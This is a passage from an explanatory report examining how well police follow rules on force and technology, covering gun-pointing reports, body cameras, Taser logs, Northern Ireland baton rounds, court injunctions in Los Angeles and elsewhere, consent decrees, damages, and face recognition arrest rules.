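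Jennings and Rubado warned that this doesn't prove the rule saves lives, because departments already keen to follow best practice may be the ones that adopt it. Their policy data also come from a single year, while some of the deaths happened long before that year. A department that introduced the rule in 2012 would count as having it even for people its officers shot in 2001.

Chicago officers have the same duty. WTTW News' *The Number of Times CPD Officers Pointed Their Guns at People Increased* (2025) counted 4,209 reported incidents in 2024, about 44% more than in 2022. Officers may have pointed their guns more often or reported it more reliably. The number of people they shot fell from 17 in 2022 to 12 in 2024.

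A senior officer told a federal judge that Chicago police had documented no unjustified cases. That is weak evidence of how officers behave unless the reviews are good, and Chicago's had fallen far behind. The court's monitors said that feedback might reach officers after they had mostly forgotten the incident. In reports on the use of force more generally, supervisors had corrected the officer in only 3% of the cases where reviewers found policy violations.

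To clear the backlog, Chicago is letting district captains review most gun-pointing cases, which they can do within two weeks. The Illinois attorney general's office worries that some captains will be hasty or inconsistent. New York's experience lends some support to that concern, because the reviewers closest to the officers there were the most lenient. Chicago's reviews may therefore become quicker but less demanding.

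### Body cameras

Supporters of body cameras hoped that officers would behave better if they knew a running camera would record even what they left out of a written report. To test this, Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, randomly assigned 2,224 officers in Washington, D.C., to wear a camera or not. The cameras had very small and statistically insignificant effects on the use of force and complaints.

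Other trials have had conflicting results. *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies. It estimated that cameras reduce the use of force by 6.8%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 19.5% to a rise of 7.9%. Complaints fell by 16.6%, with an interval from a fall of 30.0% to a fall of 0.7%. Officers may have treated people better, or people may have decided not to complain because the police had a video.

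The trials may understate the effect of cameras. An officer without a camera often works beside a colleague who has one, so both may behave more carefully, which would shrink the difference between them. Lum and colleagues thought this contamination was likely in many of the studies. Contamination can't explain why force went up in some places.

Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Increases in Police Use of Force*, examined whether the effect of cameras depended on officers' freedom to choose when to record. Across ten trials, cameras had no effect on force on average. Where officers followed the researchers' rules on recording, they used force 37% less often than on shifts without cameras. Where officers wearing cameras chose when to switch them on, they used force 71% more often. Where officers ignored the rules on shifts both with and without cameras, there was no significant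 difference.

The researchers could randomly assign cameras, but not whether officers followed the recording rules. Police forces whose officers ignored those rules may also have had weaker supervision. Switching on a camera in the middle of an argument might also provoke people. Lum and colleagues found signs that cameras reduce the use of force more when officers have less choice about recording, but they said this needed more study.

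*Monitoring Technology* (Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues, 2023) found a much larger effect in Brazil, where officers used force 61.2% less often on calls where they had cameras. The cameras also improved reporting, as incomplete reports fell by 5.9% and officers recorded 69% more domestic violence. The Policing Project's *Do Body-Worn Cameras Actually Reduce Police Use of Force?* reports that Las Vegas officers with cameras used less force and received fewer complaints, but made more arrests.

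Cameras might also endanger officers by making them too cautious. The Policing Project notes that a trial led by Barak Ariel in several countries found more assaults on officers whose cameras were always on. Lum and colleagues' combined estimate is a 15.9% rise in assaults and resistance, but the interval runs from a 4.9% fall to a 41.3% rise, so it doesn't prove that cameras increase the danger.

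The New York audits help explain why footage alone may change so little. In the last quarter of 2025, cameras captured 96% of the reported stops in Denerstein's audit from beginning to end. Yet supervisors approved 98% of stops, and the monitor found 9% of them unlawful. For most of the unlawful stops, missing video can't explain why supervisors saw nothing wrong. Footage can still be useful later, as in Chicago, where a court used it to check officers' accounts.

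### The Taser's log

The Taser's log showed nine shocks that a Baltimore officer had left out of his report, but a log can deter officers only if they expect someone to check it against the rules. In Maryland, state analysts and journalists were among those who read the logs. The analysts published summary figures, and the journalists counted the shocks that lasted more than 15 seconds.

Supervisors could have made the same check with little effort. The journalists found about 300 long shocks, or roughly two a week across the whole state. A computer can pick these out, so supervisors would need to read the reports and watch any footage only for those cases. This would be far less work than watching all officers' video.

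The Maryland data begin only when reporting became mandatory, so they can't show whether logging reduced long shocks. But officers still broke the limit despite the log. An automatic check also can't find every kind of violation, because the log doesn't show whether the person had already surrendered. Similarly, the search log of a police AI tool can show whom an officer looked up but not whether the officer had a good reason.

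### Baton rounds in Northern Ireland

Northern Ireland's police use baton rounds, plastic projectiles that officers fire from a launcher during riots. An earlier version, the plastic bullet, killed people, and its successors remained controversial. Around 2001 the chief constable began routinely referring police use of baton rounds to the Police Ombudsman, an independent office that investigates the police, so the ombudsman doesn't have to wait for a complaint.

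The Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland's *Baton Rounds Report* (2002) sets out the rules that investigators applied. Police may use force that is reasonable in the circumstances to prevent crime or make an arrest. Human rights law is stricter and requires that the force be "no more than absolutely necessary". Investigators asked whether officers had considered other options and followed their instructions and training. National police guidance also prohibited firing baton rounds from less than 20 metres unless there was a serious and immediate risk to life that police couldn't counter in another way.

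Investigators collect evidence from inside and outside the police. They read the officers' discharge reports and operational orders, listen to radio recordings, and take statements from officers and commanders. They also look for street camera footage, visit local hospitals to find injured people, and talk to witnesses and community leaders. They don't normally seize the launchers, because forensic scientists told them that an examination would show little more than that someone had fired the weapon.

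The 2002 report covers seven riots, in which police fired 36 rounds and hit 26 people, two of them twice. Rioters threw petrol bombs, acid and paving stones, and at least 117 officers were hurt. Of the 28 hits, 24 were to the leg, thigh or hip, three were to the torso, and the location of one was unknown. The ombudsman, Nuala O'Loan, concluded that every round was justified and found no misconduct.

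There was one doubt about the minimum distance. In north Belfast in July 2001, an officer fired three baton rounds at men throwing bricks, and investigators couldn't establish that the last man was more than 20 metres away. This doubt appears in the detailed account of the case, but the executive summary still describes the use of baton rounds in all seven incidents as fully in line with the guidance.

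The Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland later published its findings on all 299 baton rounds that police fired during 24 riots in 2001 and 2002. It again judged their use justified, but made 43 recommendations on matters such as warnings, record-keeping and filming. It also recommended informal discipline for six officers. Their breaches included firing a launcher after their training had lapsed, failing to record properly which weapons and ammunition police had issued and returned, and miscounting the rounds fired, which could keep investigators from examining every round.

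The ombudsman has also criticised how police train. The Police Ombudsman for Northern Ireland's *Baton round use justified during north Belfast disorder* deals with eight rounds an officer fired in July 2011. It notes that about a quarter of the 350 rounds police fired that year missed their target. In the seven earlier riots, about 22% had missed or had no confirmed hit. Officers practised on firing ranges, so the ombudsman, by then Michael Maguire, recommended training closer to the stress and movement of a riot.

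More recent reviews have relied heavily on body camera footage. In June 2025 police fired baton rounds on 32 occasions across five dates. Investigators watched more than 100 videos, totalling over 20 hours, and the ombudsman's chief executive said in early July that police had shown "considerable restraint", according to 4NI's *Police Showed 'Considerable Restraint' In Use of Baton Rounds* (2025). Two people complained about the use of force. The ombudsman's office dismissed one complaint as unfounded and was still investigating the other.

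That is at least 38 minutes of video for each use. At the same rate, reviewing the 2,431 projectiles that Los Angeles police reported firing over nine days in June 2025 would take about 1,500 hours, or 38 working weeks for one person. A large police force could staff that review, but without planning for it, the force would end up with a backlog like Chicago's.

Riots broke out again in June 2026 after a video of a stabbing in north Belfast circulated. Masked groups set fire to homes and cars and attacked people because of their race. Police used baton rounds 20 times on the night of 10 June. The ombudsman's investigators reviewed the body-camera footage and concluded that the force was proportionate (McCambridge, *Police use of water cannon and baton rounds during NI riots ‘proportionate’*).

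### What "justified" might mean

Together these four sets of findings cover 359 uses of baton rounds, and the ombudsman didn't call any of them unjustified. How much that tells us about the police depends on how good the investigators are at recognising a bad shot:

expected adverse findings = uses × share unjustified × chance that investigators recognise an unjustified use

Suppose 5% of the uses were unjustified. If investigators recognised half of those, we would expect about nine adverse findings, and seeing none would be very surprising. If they recognised only one in 50, we would expect 0.4, and seeing none would be normal. The absence of adverse findings is therefore good evidence of restraint only if investigators would recognise a substantial share of unjustified uses.

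There is evidence that the police behaved well. None of the known hits in the 2002 report was to the head. In the July 2011 case, radio recordings and street cameras supported the officers' account. The commander let officers get their launchers ready at 00:46 but did not let them fire until 01:32, after other tactics had failed. He or she withdrew that permission at 02:17, when the violence eased. Officers also knew that someone outside the police would review their actions, which should have encouraged them to be careful.

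The standard may still be lenient. When investigators couldn't prove that an officer had kept to the minimum distance, they gave the police the benefit of the doubt. They also accepted that warnings were impractical in two of the seven riots. Both decisions may have been fair, since it is hard to measure 20 metres or make an announcement while people are throwing bricks. But if investigators treat each rule as one that officers should follow when possible, they will seldom find a violation. However, the ombudsman did recommend discipline for poor records and lapsed training, and its investigations of other kinds of force have led to convictions. One former officer had used an irritant spray without warning, and another had hit a man on the head with a baton so hard that doctors placed him in a coma.

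Much of the evidence also comes from the police. Only five people in the 2002 report said a baton round had injured them, so many of the recorded hits to the leg probably came from officers' accounts or from film. A rioter with a head injury has good reason to avoid investigators, because coming forward could lead to a criminal charge. Body cameras give investigators a better view, but mainly from the officer's side. Maguire noted in the 2011 case that police units often arrived at a riot well before the teams that filmed it.

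Outside evidence sometimes also contradicts people who accuse the police. After the July 2001 riot, a man said on television news that a baton round had hit him, and he matched the description of someone an officer had hit. However, television footage contradicted what he and other witnesses said about how bad the rioting had been. He never complained to the ombudsman, so even if investigators examine every round fired, they may not hear from everyone who was struck.

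We can't tell how much automatic referral changed police conduct in Northern Ireland, because the police also replaced the old plastic bullet and no similar force kept the old system for comparison. It would be easier to find out whether the reviews are strict enough. The ombudsman could ask outside experts to judge the distance, the target and the need for each shot in a sample of the footage, without telling them its verdict. In New York, a second review of the same stops showed that supervisors had missed most of the unlawful ones.

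## Do courts, discipline and lawsuits make rules stick?

Courts can stop a police force from using a particular weapon, but they have much more trouble controlling how officers use it. Los Angeles police broke a detailed court order on foam rounds in 2025. When the judge banned the rounds from crowd control in 2026, the department seems to have obeyed, but it switched to a different launcher. Appeals courts have suspended, narrowed or overturned similar orders against federal immigration agents. Years of court supervision have had better results, although the gains can fade. Officers seldom pay anything themselves when they are sued for damages.

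### How Los Angeles got its order

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, and a judge can hold anyone who breaks it in contempt of court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Black Lives Matter*, a history of the Los Angeles case, describes two settlements, from 2000 and 2007, on how the LAPD should handle protests. Protesters sued in June 2020, alleging that officers had broken both settlements and used rubber bullets and batons on peaceful people. Judge Consuelo Marshall refused an emergency order that July because the protesters hadn't shown they would suffer irreparable harm without one.

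In April 2021 they returned with evidence that officers had fired at nonviolent demonstrators from extremely close range, and this time she agreed to issue an order. The next day, the city asked her to dissolve it. She replaced it with a looser one nine days after issuing it.

| | 19 April 2021 | 28 April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom officers may shoot with the 40mm | People who threaten serious bodily harm | People violently resisting arrest or posing an immediate threat of violence or physical harm |
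| Warning before 40mm fire | Required, unless an officer is under attack | Officers should give one if feasible |
| Forbidden targets for the 40mm | Head, neck, face, eyes, spine and the upper body generally | Head, neck, face, eyes, kidneys, chest, groin, spine |
| Distance | No closer than five feet | Five feet or more, unless someone is under attack and at risk of serious harm |

The second version also let officers fire the 37mm launcher at the ground 5 to 10 feet in front of a crowd, normally with the incident commander's approval and after an order to disperse. Only officers who had completed the department's training and met its annual requirements could use either launcher. In May, Marshall put the same terms into a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues.

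Many of these terms resemble the department's own launcher directive. The main difference was that the protesters' lawyers could now go to Marshall if supervisors ignored an improper shot. But they would have to show that the officer did not reasonably believe there was a threat, or could have given a warning and didn't.

### The contempt ruling

The LAPD fired more than 2,400 projectiles during the protests of June 2025. On 5 August the plaintiffs asked Marshall to hold the city in contempt, supporting the motion with sworn statements and video. The department's public reports were of little use as evidence. According to Rynning, its report on 9–14 June treated six days of protests as one event and described none of the 45 use-of-force incidents individually. It came out in December, after Marshall had heard the contempt arguments on 24 November.

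Meanwhile, the city asked the judge to lift the injunction altogether. It argued that some plaintiffs lacked standing, the legal right to bring the case, because they were unlikely to suffer similar injuries again. She refused in December (Daily Journal, *LA fails to undo court limits on LAPD's less-lethal launchers*, 2025).

In January 2026 Marshall found the department in contempt. According to *LAPD now barred from using foam rounds in protests* (Suter, 2026), she wrote that officers had fired at protesters who posed no immediate threat, failed to warn people, and hit them in forbidden parts of the body. Several people were shot in the head and groin. *LAPD Yanks 40mm Protest Launchers After Judge's Contempt Ruling* (Hoodline, 2026), an AI-assisted summary, mentions one person shot while seated and another hit despite raising their hands. These two cases are harder to explain as poor aim.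 A seated person is unlikely to look like an immediate threat, so the officer either broke the rule or was aiming at somebody else.

Judges use civil contempt to secure future obedience, not to punish the officers who fired. Whoever is in contempt must be able to end the penalty by complying. In *Order in Don't Shoot Portland v. City*, the court rejected sanctions that protesters had proposed against the city of Portland, Oregon, because the sanctions gave the city no way to clear itself of contempt.

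Contempt cases also take a lot of work. In *Black Lives Matter Seattle-King County v. City of Seattle* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington considered four kinds of weapon at four protests. In Los Angeles, the ruling came seven months after the shots, so an officer deciding whether to fire in June had little reason to think about what a judge might do to the city the following January.

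### A simple ban and a substitute weapon

Marshall's remedy, much simpler than her injunction, was to ban the 40mm launcher from crowd control, though officers may still use it in everyday policing. The same day, the department sent a memo that the launcher "SHALL NOT be used during any CROWD CONTROL situation", as Jany reported in *Federal judge bars LAPD from using 40mm less lethal launchers*.

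A ban like this is easier to enforce because nobody has to decide whether a warning was feasible or how dangerous someone looked. A photograph of an officer firing the green-handled launcher into a protest would be strong evidence of a violation, and a commander can prevent violations by leaving the launchers at the station.

The first major test came on 30 January, when police responded to a protest outside a federal detention centre. Police chief Jim McDonnell said the incident commander had authorised the FN303 and 37mm launchers. The 2021 terms allowed 37mm launchers under certain conditions. The FN303 fires small rounds that contain bits of metal and sometimes paint or a chemical irritant. There is no mention of 40mm rounds in the accounts of that night, so the department seems to have kept to the ban.

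But an FN303 round hit Jasmin Lomas, 25, on the cheek, about a centimetre from her eye, according to L.A. TACO's *LAPD Replaces ‘Less-Lethal’ Gun ‘Known To Maim People’ With Another ‘Less-Lethal’ Gun* (2026). She said she had been standing well behind the front of the protest. Rounds also appear to have hit a legal observer on the arm and a photojournalist twice in the chest.

McDonnell told the city's police commission that the FN303 was an alternative now that officers no longer had access to the 40mm. But the ban may not explain all of the switch, because FN303 use rose months before it. L.A. TACO found that the department used the FN303 at only one crowd event between April 2024 and June 2025, firing seven rounds. In early June 2025, officers fired more than 240.

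Whether the ban made protests safer depends on how often officers fire each weapon and how often its rounds cause serious injuries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without the ban officers would have fired 1,000 foam rounds and seriously injured 10 people. If each FN303 round is twice as likely to cause a serious injury and officers fire 400 of them instead, they will seriously injure 8 people. If they fire 600, they will seriously injure 12, and the ban will have increased serious injuries even though every officer obeyed it.

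Adam Rose of the Los Angeles Press Club generally dislikes court orders that list weapons, because police can switch to one the judge left out. He said officers had fractured one journalist's ribs and split another's chin open the previous summer, but the judge in the Press Club's lawsuit didn't hold the city in contempt because his order didn't limit the use of batons.

The department hasn't made it easy to check its compliance since then. In the LAPD's *Chief of Police Statement* (2026) on a large protest that March, McDonnell wrote that police had warned the crowd about projectiles and chemical agents, but he didn't say which weapons, if any, officers used. The department later produced a 60-page review of the 2025 protests that left out the January court order and gave no details of injuries to the public. The president of the police commission said the review should have included the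 order, according to LAist's *LAPD defends use of tear gas during 2025 immigration protests*.

### The city's objections

The City Attorney's Office said it would review the contempt ruling. The city had already appealed a separate injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (City of Los Angeles, *Appellants Opening Brief*, 2025). Judge Hernán Vera issued that injunction in September 2025 to protect journalists at protests, and the city thinks it could make officers hesitate.

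McDonnell listed other objections in the LAPD's *Chief of Police Response to Preliminary Injunction Involving Media at Protests*. He thought the definition of authorised journalists was ambiguous and could let people with bad intentions get behind police lines. He also wrote that less-lethal munitions help officers calm volatile situations, and that the city might be liable for what other agencies did while assisting it.

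The worry about other agencies is reasonable. The night after Lomas was hit, a pepper ball reportedly blinded a young man in one eye. A relative blamed the LAPD, but McDonnell said he believed federal officers were responsible. Still, the LAPD's own record gave Vera cause for concern. His opinion, *LAPC v. City of LA Order Granting PI* (2025), recounts that in 2020 officers used batons, bean-bag rounds and foam rounds on some people who weren't committing crimes, and that less than a year later they fired launchers at peaceful demonstrators at close range.

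### Cameras and reports in Chicago

When federal immigration agents arrived in Chicago in large numbers in autumn 2025, the Department of Homeland Security already required their use of force to be objectively reasonable and told them to give a warning when feasible. Journalists, protesters and clergy sued, alleging that agents were using tear gas and projectiles on peaceful people. In October Judge Sara Ellis temporarily restricted the use of these weapons and required warnings. News footage soon made her doubt that agents were obeying, so she ordered those who had body cameras to switch them on.

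In her opinion in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, published on 20 November 2025, Ellis found that the videos repeatedly contradicted what agents had written and said about violence by protesters. Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol commander in charge, had said that a rock hit him before he threw tear gas at a crowd in the Little Village neighbourhood, but he admitted under questioning that this was untrue. Ellis also noted that one agent had used ChatGPT to help write a report on the use of force.

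The Seventh Circuit, the appeals court for the region, suspended her injunction the day before she published the opinion. It considered the order too broad, because it bound a huge range of officials, including the president, and too prescriptive, because it listed forbidden weapons and tactics as a federal regulation would. The appeals judges did not rule out a narrower order. In December, after many of the agents had left Chicago, the plaintiffs asked to drop the case.

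Ellis's order to use the cameras gave the court much better evidence, but it didn't produce a lasting rule. The agents still had their own policy and the same supervisors who had failed to enforce it.

### Why appeals courts lifted the other orders

In Minneapolis, Judge Katherine Menendez ruled in January 2026 that agents had probably violated the rights of people observing and protesting against them. She barred agents from using pepper spray and similar weapons on anyone protesting peacefully without obstructing them. The Eighth Circuit suspended her order later that month. It thought the order protected too many people and was too vague, since agents would have to predict what Menendez would count as peaceful and unobstructive. But agents arguably have to make much the same judgement anyway, because the Constitution already forbids them to attack peaceful protesters for what they say.

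The order in Portland had a clearer condition. Judge Michael Simon barred federal agents at the city's immigration office from using crowd-control munitions unless someone posed an imminent threat of physical harm. He also barred them from firing at anyone's head, neck or torso unless deadly force was justified, and ordered them to wear more visible identifying marks. The Ninth Circuit overturned the whole injunction on 10 November in *Dickinson v. Trump* (2026).

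Judge Kenneth Lee wrote for the majority that protesters had thrown bricks, blocked vehicles and attacked agents. He concluded that agents may use nonlethal force to clear a crowd and restore order without waiting for an imminent threat. The plaintiffs, peaceful protesters and journalists exposed to tear gas or pepper balls, claimed that agents had targeted them for exercising their right to free speech. Lee found no evidence of that motive and thought the plaintiffs were more likely "unfortunate collateral casualties" of efforts to control the crowd. He also objected that Simon had protected everyone who protested or reported at the building, not only the five people who sued.

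Judge Ana de Alba agreed that three parts of the injunction were too broad, but would have kept the ban on shots at the head, neck or torso. The ban was probably the easiest part to enforce, because agents wouldn't have needed to work out who was peaceful and could still have used tear gas to clear the street. Even with the ban, stray shots would have caused some head injuries.

In April 2026 a different panel of the same appeals court had been more sympathetic to protesters in Los Angeles. It ruled that journalists and protesters there would probably succeed in showing that federal officers had retaliated against them. But it told the lower court to narrow the injunction because it covered people at any protest in the area who weren't part of the lawsuit, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ninth Circuit Orders Narrower Injunction in LA Protest Case* (2026). In *Legal Alert*, a memo to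 the Long Beach city council, McIntosh (2026) described the same ruling as upholding the injunction.

A new order in July forbids agents to disperse the plaintiffs or to use force to stop people from documenting immigration enforcement, according to MyNewsLA's *Fed Judge Orders DHS to Stop Using Force Against Journalists in LACo* (2026). An order that protects particular plaintiffs is easier to defend on appeal but harder for agents to follow. An agent firing tear gas at a crowd of 2,000 can't tell whether five of them are plaintiffs. The agent can either treat everyone as protected, which widens the order's effect, or fire and risk violating it.

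The Portland decision may also help Los Angeles challenge Marshall's 2021 conditions, which require a threat or violent resistance before officers can fire 40mm rounds. But the Portland plaintiffs claimed retaliation for speech, while Marshall's order rested on the constitutional limit on excessive force. The weapons also differ, since a foam round is aimed at one person and gas is released to move a crowd.

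These rulings leave judges few ways to word an order. If they list the forbidden weapons, police can use one that isn't listed, and an appeals court may think the list resembles a regulation. If they use general words such as "peaceful", the order may be too vague. The alleged misuse has been widespread. *Immigration officials misused weapons hundreds of times during protests, report finds* (Morrissey, 2026) describes improper use of tear gas, pepper balls and rubber bullets from Los Angeles to Minneapolis. The number of cases suggests the problem goes beyond a few agents.

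### Supervision that lasts for years

A federal consent decree is a reform agreement that a judge supervises, usually with the help of an independent monitor. Since 1994 the US Justice Department has been able to sue police forces that show a pattern of unconstitutional conduct, and many of these cases end in such an agreement. A decree can cover training, investigations, discipline and data at once, so a department can't satisfy it by replacing one launcher with another. The monitor also keeps checking compliance, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove each new violation.

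Los Angeles entered a consent decree in 2001 after a corruption scandal. Stone, Foglesong and Cole (2009), in *Policing Los Angeles Under a Consent Decree*, found that officers' use of serious force had fallen every year since 2004. Some officers said the decree inhibited them, but the researchers found no sign that police were doing less policing. Officers were making more stops and arrests than before.

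Studies of several cities also suggest that decrees help. Powell, Meitl and Worrall (2017), in *Police Consent Decrees and the Reduction in Federal Civil Rights Litigation*, estimated that decrees reduced the risk of civil rights lawsuits against the police by 23% to 36%. Goh (2020), in *Going Local*, found that decrees with a court-appointed monitor were associated with 29% fewer police killings. Neither study was an experiment, and some of the police forces would probably have improved anyway, because the Justice Department tends to step in when a force is doing especially badly.

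Federal intervention may also do serious harm. Devi and Fryer (2020), in *Policing the Police*, studied federal investigations, which come before any decree. Crime fell after most of them. But in five cities where the investigation followed a notorious incident of police violence, they estimated almost 900 additional homicides over two years. They suspected that officers had sharply reduced their contact with the public. In Chicago, such contacts fell by almost 90% in the month after the investigation was announced, although the police also introduced a longer form for recording stops at about that time. These findings support the hesitation argument more strongly than anything in the New York shooting data, but they concern officers who stopped doing proactive work, not officers who waited too long to defend themselves.

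The evidence is mixed on whether reforms last after federal supervision ends. *Can Federal Intervention Bring Lasting Improvement in Local Policing?* (Davis, Henderson and Ortiz, 2005) found most of Pittsburgh's reforms still in place soon after the main part of its decree ended. *Examining the Sustainability of Pattern or Practice Police Misconduct Reform* (Chanin, 2015) found that departments had difficulty sustaining their progress. Los Angeles left federal supervision in 2013 and was in contempt over its foam rounds 13 years later. Its decree dealt mainly with other problems, so this isn't a clear case of backsliding, but it suggests that reform in one area of policing doesn't automatically carry over to another.

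Decrees also depend on government support. In May 2025 the Justice Department moved to abandon the agreements it had negotiated with Minneapolis and Louisville. Minneapolis still had a separate court-enforceable agreement with the state of Minnesota, so its police remained under some supervision.

### Who pays the damages

People injured by the police can also sue for money. Carol Sobel, a lawyer for the Los Angeles protesters, told Jany that the LAPD would bankrupt the city by refusing to follow the law. Lawsuits are a serious threat to the city's finances, but officers have much less to worry about.

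Schwartz (2014), in *Police Indemnification*, collected data on civil rights cases against the police in 44 large American jurisdictions between 2006 and 2011. Plaintiffs won or settled about 9,225 cases and received more than $730 million. Officers contributed in about 38 of these cases (0.41%) and paid roughly $150,000 in total (0.02% of the money). Their employers paid nearly all the rest.

Damages could still improve conduct if cities responded to the cost by training or disciplining their officers. But the cost may not affect a police chief either if the city pays it from its general budget. Smaller towns often have liability insurance, and *How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (Rappaport, 2017) describes how insurers can require better policies and training as a condition of cover. An insurer has its own money at stake, and it can raise a town's premiums without the police union's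 agreement.

### The Taser's warnings

The supplier may be liable too, particularly if it knew about a danger and didn't warn anyone. In 2008 a police officer in Charlotte, North Carolina, fired a Taser into the chest of 17-year-old Darryl Turner and held down the trigger for 37 seconds. Turner died, and his family sued Taser International (now Axon). In 2011 a jury found the company negligent for failing to warn about the risk to the heart and awarded $10 million. An appeals court upheld the finding of negligence in 2013 but ordered a new trial on the amount.

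By then the company had issued its 2009 warning about chest shots. Warning about a danger weakens an injured person's claim against the supplier, but it can strengthen the claim against the city, because the plaintiff's lawyer can argue that the officer should have known about the danger.

Reuters identified 442 wrongful-death lawsuits over incidents in which police had used Tasers (*As Taser warns of more and more risks, cities bear a burden in court*, 2017). Cities and their insurers had paid at least $172 million to resolve such cases. As the manufacturer added warnings, police forces had to choose between following advice that could make the weapon hard to use and taking on more of the legal risk themselves.

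We can see how this affects incentives by dividing up the cost of one death:

supplier's cost = damages × supplier's share of the blame

Suppose a jury awards $2 million for a death. Without a warning, it would split the blame equally between the supplier and the city, and each would pay $1 million. If a warning reduces the supplier's share to 5%, the supplier pays $100,000 and the city pays $1.9 million. The total award is the same, but the supplier saves $900,000 whether or not any officer read the warning.

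This could make people safer if the city, which now faces nearly the whole bill, trained its officers to aim lower and disciplined those who didn't. Police in Maryland were still firing at people's chests five years after the warning, so this either didn't happen there or didn't work well enough. The warning may still have reduced chest shots, but there are no figures from before 2009 to compare.

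A supplier that expects to keep paying for injuries has more reason to change the product. Axon builds a five-second limit into the Taser, but police forces can disable it. A force that does so takes on a risk that Axon could have removed by making the limit permanent.

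## Do police follow the rules they are given for AI?

Police often break the best-known rule on face recognition, which requires independent evidence before an arrest. Detroit police now have few opportunities to break it because they have almost stopped using the software. In New Orleans, officers received live face recognition alerts for about two years despite a city ordinance that restricted the technology. Forbidden uses have also shown up in logs of licence-plate searches, but mainly where officers typed in their real reasons.

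### A lead, not an identification

A face recognition search starts with a "probe" image, usually a still from a security camera. The software compares the face with a database of mugshots or driver's licence photographs and returns the most similar faces. An analyst compares them with the probe and picks a candidate or rejects them all. If the analyst picks someone, the detective receives a name. Under the standard rule, the name is only a lead, so the detective must find other evidence linking that person to the crime before asking a judge for an arrest warrant. To issue one, the judge needs probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to believe the person committed the crime.

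The extra evidence matters because the software can return lookalikes even when the culprit isn't in the database. Wessler notes that the International Association of Chiefs of Police calls a result "a strong clue, and nothing more". Suppliers give similar warnings. One Louisiana law enforcement agency acknowledged in its contract with Clearview AI, a face recognition company, that officers "must conduct further research" to verify identities. Its officers still obtained a warrant for Randal Quran Reid based on a match alone. Reid, who lived in Georgia and had never been to Louisiana, spent nearly a week in jail.

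Many versions of the rule don't specify how much evidence is enough. Under Detroit's 2019 policy, a match was not a positive identification, and officers had to establish any connection to the crime through "further investigation". A detective who showed the matched photograph to a witness could claim to have met that requirement.

### Records from 23 departments

The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (2025) is a rare attempt to check compliance across many police forces. Reporters identified 75 American departments that use face recognition, and 40 of them shared records of cases in which it led to arrests. The records from 17 departments lacked enough detail to show whether officers had looked for other evidence. Of the remaining 23, 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence, in most cases against their own policies.

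That is 65% of the departments with usable records, but it doesn't measure the share of arrests that broke the rule. Among all 40 departments that shared records, the proportion could be from 38% to 80%, depending on what happened in the 17 with thin records. The 35 departments that shared no records could be better or worse.

The newspaper also found eight people whom police had wrongfully arrested after a face recognition match. *Facial recognition systems are flawed and biased* (Lazzaro, 2025) reports that police didn't check alibis in six of the eight cases and didn't collect key evidence in five. They ignored the suspect's physical characteristics in three cases and contradictory evidence in two. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, for example, DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to somebody other than Nijeer Parks, the man police arrested.

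These failures are harder to excuse than a bad shot with a foam round. An officer at a riot may have a second to decide, but a detective usually has days or months, so stress and the danger of hesitating can't explain why the detective didn't ask where the suspect had been.

Christopher Gatlin's case in St. Louis shows how detectives can follow the steps of an investigation without properly testing a facial recognition match. Two men had beaten a security guard on a train platform, and the only image of one attacker was blurry and showed a face partly hidden by a hood and a surgical mask. The city's policy said that results were "nonscientific" and should not be the sole basis for a decision, and the software's user manual called for a high-quality image. Detectives searched with the blurry image, picked Gatlin from the results, and showed his photograph to the guard eight months after the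 attack. The guard had a brain injury and said he remembered very little. He first put Gatlin's picture in the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective then encouraged him to imagine the men in stocking caps, and he chose Gatlin.

Gatlin spent 16 months in jail. After a judge watched the body camera video of the line-up and threw out the identification, prosecutors dropped the charges. At the hearing, the lead detective agreed that this line-up was not a reliable way to identify a suspect.

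Better software wouldn't have prevented all eight arrests. In Miami, police correctly matched Jason Vernau to a man in a bank's security video. But Vernau was cashing a legitimate cheque for $1,500, and the bank had sent police the wrong clip. Police never checked the time of the transaction. If they had treated the match as a lead, they would probably have found the mistake before he spent three days in jail.

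### The known cases since then

Lauren Yu and Nathan Wessler of the ACLU later listed 14 people whom police had wrongfully arrested because of false matches. They left out Vernau, presumably because his match was accurate. Three of the arrests, in New York, Tennessee and Orlando, happened after the newspaper published its investigation in January 2025. Others happened earlier but took longer to come to light. By June 2026 the count was 15, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026).

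The true number is certainly higher. The ACLU's list of 14 includes only one arrest by New York City police, that of Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller than the suspect. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* reports that the Legal Aid Society, which defends people who can't afford a lawyer, says it has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years.

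Defendants can't challenge a face recognition match they don't know about. Miami police ran 2,500 searches over four years, which led to at least 186 arrests, but only 7% of defendants learned that police had used the software, according to Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*. An assistant chief said the department was revising its policy to require disclosure in every case. Most states have no law explicitly requiring police or prosecutors to disclose their use of face recognition. Without disclosure, officers who break the rules are very unlikely to be caught, which weakens deterrence.

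A figure from New York is closer to a compliance rate, though for a different rule. CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026), an article by a company that sells face recognition software, reports that the city's police ran about 26,000 searches, about 8,700 of them without the required supervisor's check. If that is right, police followed the rule in roughly two-thirds of searches. The skipped checks don't show that any match was wrong or that anyone was arrested. Completed checks may also involve little scrutiny, since New York supervisors approve nearly all street stops, whether or not they are lawful.

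In a November 2026 report on police face recognition, the city's Department of Investigation found that the police largely complied with a law requiring them to publish their surveillance policies, but identified gaps in training, oversight and record-keeping.

### Matches from outside the police

A police force can train its own analysts, but its officers may also receive face matches from outside the force. Police in Reno, Nevada, arrested Jason Killinger after a casino's system matched his face, according to *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026). The officers hadn't run a search, so a check that applied only to police searches would not have caught the mistake.

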